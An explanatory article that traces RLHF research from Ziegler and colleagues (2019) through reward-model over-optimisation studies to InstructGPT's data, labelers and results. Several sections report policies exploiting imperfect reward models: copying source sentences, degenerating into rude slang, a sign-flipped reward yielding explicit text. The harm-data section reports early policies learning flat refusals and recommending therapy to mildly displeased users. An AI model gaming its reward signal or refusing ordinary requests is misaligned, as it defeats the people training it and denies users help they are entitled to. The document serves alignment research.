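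The idea of such a penalty came from earlier work on generating sequences. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) trained a model to maximise a reward while staying close to the sequence model it started from, with rules of music theory as one source of reward. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots two months before Ziegler and colleagues published. The rewards came from automatic measures of the conversation, such as the sentiment of the user's replies, the length of the chat and whether the bot asked questions. Without the penalty, a bot learned to ask a question at every turn and to fill its 30-token limit, with lines like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots spoke plausible English and became more polite and cheerful.

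Raters scored the bots with the penalty clearly higher than the bots without it, but rated their quality no higher than that of the model training had started from. Users could also vote individual lines up or down, but they voted so rarely, even when instructed to, that bots trained on the votes did worse than bots trained on the sentiment of users' replies.

### Five thousand answers for a change of style

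For the style tasks, labelers working through Scale AI, a company that supplies human labels, read a short excerpt from a book and four possible continuations. In one task they chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other the most "vividly descriptive". The researchers also gave the labelers about 50 examples that the researchers had labeled themselves.

Policies trained on 5,000 such answers wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's in 88 percent of comparisons for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. Policies trained on 20,000 answers were hardly better. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a senior constable at a police counter, and the constable smiles in all three sample continuations from the policy trained for happiness.

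Labelers also preferred this policy 77 percent of the time over one trained with the penalty on the Amazon classifier. The classifier had learned to recognize happy product reviews, which made it a poor guide to fiction. For example, the policy trained on it continued a tense scene, where a woman rises to face a man called Gunnar, with "I love this whole room."

These tasks are easy for the method because a labeler can recognise a happy sentence at a glance, and earlier work had found that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples. Hugging Face later reproduced the style results with nearly identical learning curves, although it had to replace some of OpenAI's data that had been lost.

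### Sixty thousand answers and a habit of copying

Summarization was a harder task. The prompts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers cut each text to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end and had the policy continue from there. They told labelers to choose a useful summary that accurately stated the important points, and to penalize anything that wasn't in the source. The main policies learned from 60,000 of the labelers' choices.

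After this training, the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source instead of summarising. Labelers still preferred its output to the human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news. The table compares the policy with GPT-2 before this training, a version fine-tuned with supervised learning to imitate the reference summaries, and a version that had both kinds of training. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles.

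| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of references | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| 60,000 choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Both | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Copying helped keep summaries accurate, because a sentence lifted from the article usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or ran separate sentences together, and OpenAI described their summaries as often simply untrue. The copying policy also skipped useless openings. It copied the first three words of a Reddit post 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post began with something like "hi" or "okay". The labels may have had little to do with this, since GPT-2 skipped such openings too.

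One explanation is that copying was the easiest way for the policy to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and the copied sentences were accurate. The labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so they chose these sentences, and training then made the policy copy more often.

This explains why labelers preferred copying to bad paraphrases, but not why they preferred it to the reference summaries, which Ziegler and colleagues read and found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the reference summary 97 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 89 percent on news, and they slightly preferred those sentences to the trained policy's summaries on both. The researchers concluded that labelers had been taking a shortcut. For people who want to work fast, checking whether a summary is copied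 is much quicker than reading an article and comparing four summaries of it. OpenAI's post describes the labelers' rule as "if the summary copies, then select it".

The figures on agreement fit this only loosely. When two of the researchers chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Two labelers agreed 46 percent of the time, and a researcher and a labeler 38 percent. If labelers had merely been careless, they should have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other. A shared habit would make them agree more often with each other. But the estimate for researchers and labelers rests on 100 questions and has an error of 5 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance.

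The robot hand from 2017 had fooled people who could not see depth. Here the labelers could see the whole article, and a better view would not have helped. The reward model and PPO worked as intended, but they reproduced what the labelers chose rather than what the researchers had asked them to choose. Because the same labelers then graded the result, its 96 percent win over human writing proves little. The researchers called this way of evaluating a model "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

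An early hint of trouble was that the version with both kinds of training had the highest ROUGE score, yet labelers preferred the pure copier to it 80 percent of the time on Reddit posts. But ROUGE is also a weak measure of summary quality, and the copying may depend on details of the run. Hugging Face tried one summarisation run with the released code, found training brittle, and could not easily reproduce the copying.

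### From a continuous stream of labels to batches

The 2017 experiments with Pong had shown the danger of collecting all the labels before training, so Ziegler and colleagues collected them throughout. They paused PPO whenever labeling fell behind schedule, and refitted the reward model 19 times during training. For comparison, they also trained policies "offline", using only labels on texts that the original model had written.

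For style, it made no difference. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy with continuous labels 64 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 65 percent on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit. The figure of 64 percent comes from its table of human evaluations, which sets out how the researchers made each comparison, and is the better one to use.)

This is weaker support for continuous collection than it seems. Training runs vary considerably, and repeating them with human labels was too expensive. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 labels was preferred to one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time. The extra labels probably did no harm, so a gap of that size can probably arise by chance, and the gap between continuous and offline labels is not much bigger. The researchers acknowledged that the corresponding gap in ROUGE might be largely noise.

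Online training ran label collection, reward model training and PPO as one interlocking system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find the bug, then switch back. Labels also had to return within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. Scale AI tested its freelancers by mixing in questions whose answers trusted labelers had already agreed on, but by the time a freelancer failed, the reward model might already have learned from some of that person's answers. The test questions also used text from the original GPT-2, so they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed. The researchers said they failed to catch the copying shortcut because quality control was difficult in this setting.

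The researchers decided to use batches in future. Labelers judge a large set of texts from the current policy, the researchers check the answers and fit the reward model, and PPO trains the policy against the fixed reward model. The cycle then repeats with texts from the new policy. Within a cycle, the policy can again move towards texts that nobody has judged, so the KL penalty matters more for holding it back. OpenAI's follow-up on summaries, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, lists collecting comparisons, training the reward model and reinforcement learning as separate steps. Labelers compare two summaries per question rather than four.

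### A reversed sign

One accident came from the code rather than the labels. While reorganising the program for the sentiment task, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, because a policy that earns reward for drifting away from GPT-2 soon stops writing English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two errors cancelled where the penalty was concerned. In effect, the policy was maximising

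− r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

It looked for the text that labelers would like least, and the penalty kept that text fluent.

The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. In this case the labelers had followed the researchers' instructions, and the policy learned what to write from their accurate answers. The penalty didn't prevent this either, because it measures only how far the policy's probabilities have moved from GPT-2's, and GPT-2 had learned from the web.

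Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while this happened and found out when the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run that is going wrong, much as the Andon cord in Toyota's factories lets any worker halt the production line.

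## Getting reliable labels, and how far to optimise against them

After the 2019 models copied their summaries from the source text, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI put much of their effort into the labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

### Training the labelers

They trained on Reddit posts and collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries. They worked in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. They gave new labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They also paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so labelers earned nothing extra by taking shortcuts.

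Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to say. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who knows the post tends to miss. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. To track agreement throughout the project, the researchers had several labelers answer some of the same questions and answered some themselves.

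Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (±4 points), compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In 2019, by contrast, researchers had agreed with each other far more often than with labelers. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove, since two researchers would pick different summaries on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

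The models were also larger than in 2019, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning started from models already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model about ten times its size trained only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After correcting for length, labelers preferred its summaries to the reference summaries about 65 percent of the time.

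That is far below the 96 percent of 2019, but it is much better evidence because these judges largely shared the researchers' idea of a good summary. Copying had also declined. The trained models copied less than the pretrained ones, as measured by the word pairs a summary shares with its source.

The new labelers repeated one odd result from 2019: on news articles, they also preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary. The researchers read the labelers' explanations and found them reasonable. Many of the reference summaries omitted a main point, apparently because they were meant for readers who had seen the headline, and others contained facts that were not in the article. So the 2019 labelers' preference for copied sentences may have been partly sound, at least for news.

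### Predicted and actual preference

Even with good labels, a reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited range of summaries. To find out how hard they could optimise against one, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that each policy ended up a different distance from its starting point. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

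The reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more as the distance grew. People did like them more at first, but then their preference levelled off and fell while the prediction kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's judgement. By then the policy wrote in rude, breathless slang. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics ended with a demand to change some policy.

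This over-optimisation also happened when the researchers optimised for ROUGE, the word-overlap score, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level. Each point on such a curve requires a new round of human comparisons, so finding out what moved the peak was expensive.

### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

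They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training of the policy: the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the original model follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They plotted the gold score against d = √KL. The square root is a natural choice because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows in proportion to it. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, had given this explanation earlier that year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had found that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL for much of training.

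The two fitted curves are

- best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the original policy scores 0 and the gold scores have a variance of 1. The coefficient α determines how much the policy gains per unit of distance before the losses begin, and β determines how quickly the losses grow. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate very close to that point.

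To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope, α − 2βd, to zero. This gives d = α/2β and a gold score of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With round numbers chosen for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2:

- The peak is at d = 2.5, where R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25.
- The KL divergence there is 2.5², or 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.
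- With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and R has slipped to 1.16, although the winning answer's proxy score is higher than before.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^{α/β − 1}, where the gold score equals βd.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and the formula still fitted, which is stronger support than a good fit to the results they used to choose it.

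They also considered why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, the gold score rises by only half a point on average for each point gained in the proxy score. Noise of this kind therefore slows progress but never reverses it. They attributed the reversal mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a reward model may go on giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. In related experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

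The gold model stands in for people, but it also makes mistakes. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but it cannot measure how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues named this as its main limitation, citing the robot hand that only seemed to grasp.

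### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, as the reward model grew, α hardly changed but β fell steadily, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment covered only two policy sizes, so this result is only suggestive.

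The KL penalty did less than Ziegler and colleagues had hoped. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. They warned that other training settings might change this result.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons made a large difference, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not help. Above the 2,000 threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

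Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, a policy trained on M comparisons and allowed a KL divergence of K can improve the average reward by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt, and the best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. It follows that K should grow roughly with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

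They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed √log M, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the data grows 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, a fit with log M was about as good, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted existing answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and no people supplied labels.

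### New labels every week

A limit on distance leaves the reward model fixed. The alternative is to keep collecting labels on what the policy now writes, as in the 2017 experiments. Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model on any subject they liked and chose between two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers used their best policy to collect new comparisons, mixed these with all the earlier ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers, roughly once a week. They deployed several versions at once because a heavily trained policy tends to give similar answers, which are dull to compare.

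The weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness. Earlier, the team had collected 44,000 with an initial model and 52,000 with best-of-n sampling, usually the best of 16. As the answers improved, people's choices between them became harder to predict. The final reward model predicted 74 percent of choices correctly in the oldest data, 70 percent in the best-of-n data and 67 percent in the newest.

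To check whether more data alone explained the gain, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings and equal numbers of comparisons. One used only the oldest data and the other an even mixture of all three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons between better answers. It is weaker evidence that the weekly schedule helped, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling and the crowdworkers had probably improved over the project.

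Bai and colleagues controlled their labels less strictly than OpenAI did. They let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement, hoping that variety would make up for less checking. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. Variety did not correct every error. For example, crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although the instructions told them that lying isn't helpful.

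Over-optimisation appeared here too. The researchers split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained policies against the first model and scored them with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. The test probably understates the problem, because two models fitted to the same crowdworkers' choices can make the same mistakes.

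The data on harm produced a more visible case. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data had few examples of thoughtful responses to dangerous requests. Flat refusals scored very well, and some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this.

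Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated rounds can gain. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds.

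Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated rounds of RLHF. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But the results depended heavily on where each round's policy started, and from some starting points the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

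### Judges that write out their reasoning

Many newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write a verdict, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes on stories. Each policy wrote new pairs of stories, a smaller judge picked the better story in each pair, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner.

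One policy, trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, rose to a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once, but they produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Larger judges generally trained better policies, which fits the 2022 results, but a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how much a policy could safely learn from it. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

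## Taking the tasks from customers' prompts

In OpenAI's experiments on text up to 2020, the researchers chose the tasks: cheerful fiction, vivid description, and summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, they took most of the training tasks from prompts written by customers who were already using one of the company's models. Paid labelers still judged which answers were better.

### Prompts from the Playground

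OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' own software send text to the model and receive a continuation. It also ran the Playground, a web page where customers could type a prompt and read the answer. Ouyang and colleagues used only Playground prompts sent to an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had deployed in January 2021. They excluded everything that customers' finished products sent through the API, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model there, they saw a pop-up notice that OpenAI could train later models on their prompts.

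The researchers then dropped near-duplicates, which they found by looking for long shared openings, and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user. (An appendix to the paper gives the cap as roughly 200 per organisation.) Without a cap, one company trying out a thousand versions of an advert could have taken up a noticeable share of the data. The average customer was far below the cap, supplying about six of the prompts for reinforcement learning, which implies a little over 5,000 customers. The researchers put all of each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data.

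According to the paper, the researchers filtered out training prompts that contained personal data, but according to OpenAI's announcement, human annotators removed the personal details from the prompts.

Labelers sorted the prompts by type. About 46 percent asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advert, 12 percent asked open questions, 11 percent asked it to brainstorm, and 8 percent were chat. Only 4 percent asked for summaries, which OpenAI had worked on for the previous two years. At least 96 percent of the data was in English. The paper includes invented prompts modelled on the real ones, such as a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career and one for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

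Customers seldom sent instructions like these to plain GPT-3, which did not reliably follow them. To train the first InstructGPT model, the researchers therefore had labelers write the prompts. Some were tasks the labelers made up. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and the right answers. A third group came from people's applications for the API waitlist. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first rewrote their planned uses of the API as vague, general tasks.

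### Demonstrations, rankings and PPO

The training had three steps, each with its own set of prompts:

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Written by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

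So customers wrote only 11 percent of the prompts in the first step, but 80 percent in the second and all of them in the third. The labelers' figure for the first step is somewhat inflated because, when a labeler wrote an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several prompts from it, each with a different selection of examples.

In the first step, labelers wrote the answers they would want to see, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, making 16 passes over the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop training. But further passes improved both its reward model scores and people's ratings of its answers.

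In the second step, labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. Most of the answers came from models that had been through only the first step. Ranking K answers settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs:

- K = 4 gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons.
- K = 9 gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues had asked only for the best of four texts, which gives three comparisons. The InstructGPT rankings cover 33,207 prompts with 6 to 36 pairs each, so they contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed. The 2020 summarisation work had about 65,000.

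These comparisons carry less information than their number suggests. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A above C adds nothing new. They also caused a practical problem. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one big dataset, the same answer came up in as many as eight different places, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. The reward model scores each answer once, and the loss for the ranking is

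loss = − [1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler ranked higher in a pair, y_l is the one ranked lower, and the sum runs over all pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) turns a difference between scores into a probability, so this is the Bradley-Terry model again. The fraction in front gives a ranking of nine answers the same weight as a ranking of four.

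Suppose the labeler's order is A, B, C, D and the reward model scores them 1.5, 1.0, 0 and 0.5. The model ranks C and D in the wrong order.

| Pair | Difference in scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| A over D | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| B over D | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| C over D | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The average is 0.46, and the reversed pair accounts for over a third of the total, so training pushes harder on that pair than on any other. D's score moves the most because all three of its pairs push it down, while the pushes on C mostly cancel.

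The researchers used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). Reward models with 175 billion parameters were sometimes unstable in training and would have made PPO require much more computing power. Before the third step, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

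The third step used PPO with a KL penalty, as in the earlier work on text. The policy generated 256,000 answers, about eight for each customer's prompt, and people made no judgments during this step.

The InstructGPT models that became the API's default in January 2022 were trained on the same human data as those in the paper, but with a "slightly different training method", according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI later described that method as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This method doesn't use PPO, but OpenAI did use PPO for a version it released in November 2022.

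### Abilities that training damaged

Training with PPO on customers' prompts made the model worse at other tasks. The table gives scores for the largest models on four public tests, without worked examples in the prompt. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage. In DROP, the questions require counting or comparing figures in the passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a scene.

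| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that companies would avoid a method that charged much of it. Their remedy, in the last column, was to keep practising the original task. During PPO, they mixed in passages from GPT-3's pretraining data and rewarded the policy for predicting them well. The full objective, to be maximised, is

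average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

In the first average, x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and ρ is the model trained on demonstrations. In the second, z is a passage of pretraining text. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. When γ is zero, the objective is the same as in 2019. They called the version with the extra term PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT refers to this version.

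Using the smallest policy, the researchers tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which also holds the policy close to an earlier model, could replace the pretraining term. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, performance on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason for the incomplete recovery is that the penalty is computed only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does not measure changes in the model's predictions on other text, such as a French newspaper article, whereas the pretraining term can.

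Even after the repair, the model trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation, and its DROP score had hardly improved. But most of the fall on DROP had happened before PPO, in the model trained only on demonstrations, and that model scored as well as GPT-3 when its prompt included four worked examples. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be in the form of the answers rather than the ability to find them, because answers are scored by how closely their words match a short target.

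### What the labelers preferred

Labelers tested the models by comparing their answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time (±3 points).

GPT-3 might have lost only because it hadn't been set up properly, so the researchers also tested it with a prefix of worked examples. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they used the one with the highest reward model score. InstructGPT still won 71 ± 4 percent of the time. It also won on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

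When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 tended to respond with more requests. In a reply printed by Axios, InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth.

Some tasks, such as summarising a document, call for an answer that uses only the information supplied. On these tasks, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 did so 41 percent of the time, with all model sizes pooled. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

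When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models did not differ, and when the researchers requested offensive text, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. It had learned to follow the prompt, and during training the labelers had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed that order for the final evaluations, so labelers then applied a different standard from the one used to train the reward model.

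InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 in tests that compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences differing only in, say, "he" and "she". An unbiased model would rate both equally likely. When InstructGPT was instructed to be respectful, the probabilities differed more.

The labels also affected the model's style. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect they caused this by telling labelers to reward answers that expressed uncertainty. The model also accepted false premises too readily. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

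The researchers also compared InstructGPT with the main alternative at the time, fine-tuning a model on public datasets of language tasks rewritten as instructions. They trained one 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from one such collection, FLAN, and another on about a million from a second, T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time.

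Learning from preferences accounts for only part of that. Labelers preferred a model trained only on demonstrations, which had seen fewer than 13,000 prompts, to the FLAN and T0 models roughly seven times out of ten. InstructGPT beat the demonstration-only model 73 percent of the time. So the choice of tasks and example answers gave a large advantage before any ranking, and the later steps added another of similar size. The public datasets used for FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and questions with a fixed answer, which made up about 18 percent of what customers asked for. But the test favoured InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same source as its training data. On a different mix of tasks, FLAN and T0 would presumably have done better.

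### Forty people's preferences

About 40 contractors did the labelling. OpenAI hired them through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork and selected them with a screening test in four parts:

- They flagged prompts and answers that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers checked their flags against their own.
- They ranked answers to customers' prompts, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
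- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed tact, which the researchers marked out of 7.
- They said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

The rough pass marks were 75 percent agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. The researchers included the fourth part because they wanted a team that could together spot many kinds of offence, and OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group.

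Of the nineteen labelers who answered an anonymous survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time (±1.5), about as often as the researchers in the 2020 summarisation study had. A second group, hired to check the results and not given a screening test, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time (±1.3). Its members produced no training data but preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. The researchers also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups used in training.

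That is decent evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. It is weaker evidence about people unlike them, since the second group came from the same two suppliers. The training data also can't show where labelers disagreed, because only one person labeled most comparisons, to save money.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the labelers' choices reflected their instructions, the fact that they were paid, and who was paying them. The researchers had written those instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room, so the data reflected their preferences too. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) made the point more sharply in *Structured Like a Language Model*, a study that applies psychoanalysis and media theory to InstructGPT. They argued that OpenAI's researchers passed on their own judgements by selecting and instructing "precarious contractor labour", and that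 the description of how the labelers were trained could also describe how the model was trained.

The customers did not represent the general public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Customers' interests could also differ from those of the people using their products. The paper's example is a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

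Labelers, rather than customers, judged the answers. They did not know who had sent a prompt or what the answer was for, so they guessed at the customer's intention and skipped prompts that were too unclear. Because no customer rated the answers, the researchers had no measure of how often these guesses were wrong.

### Pay, and a separate contract in Kenya

Ouyang and colleagues did not publish what the labelers earned. In their survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair and the other two were neutral, but the survey was voluntary and fewer than half of the labelers answered it. TechSpot later reported that two OpenAI contractors had told NBC News they earned $15 an hour. One of them, Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, is named among the labelers in the InstructGPT paper's acknowledgments. That pay was for work on ChatGPT, so he and others may have earned a different amount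 on InstructGPT.

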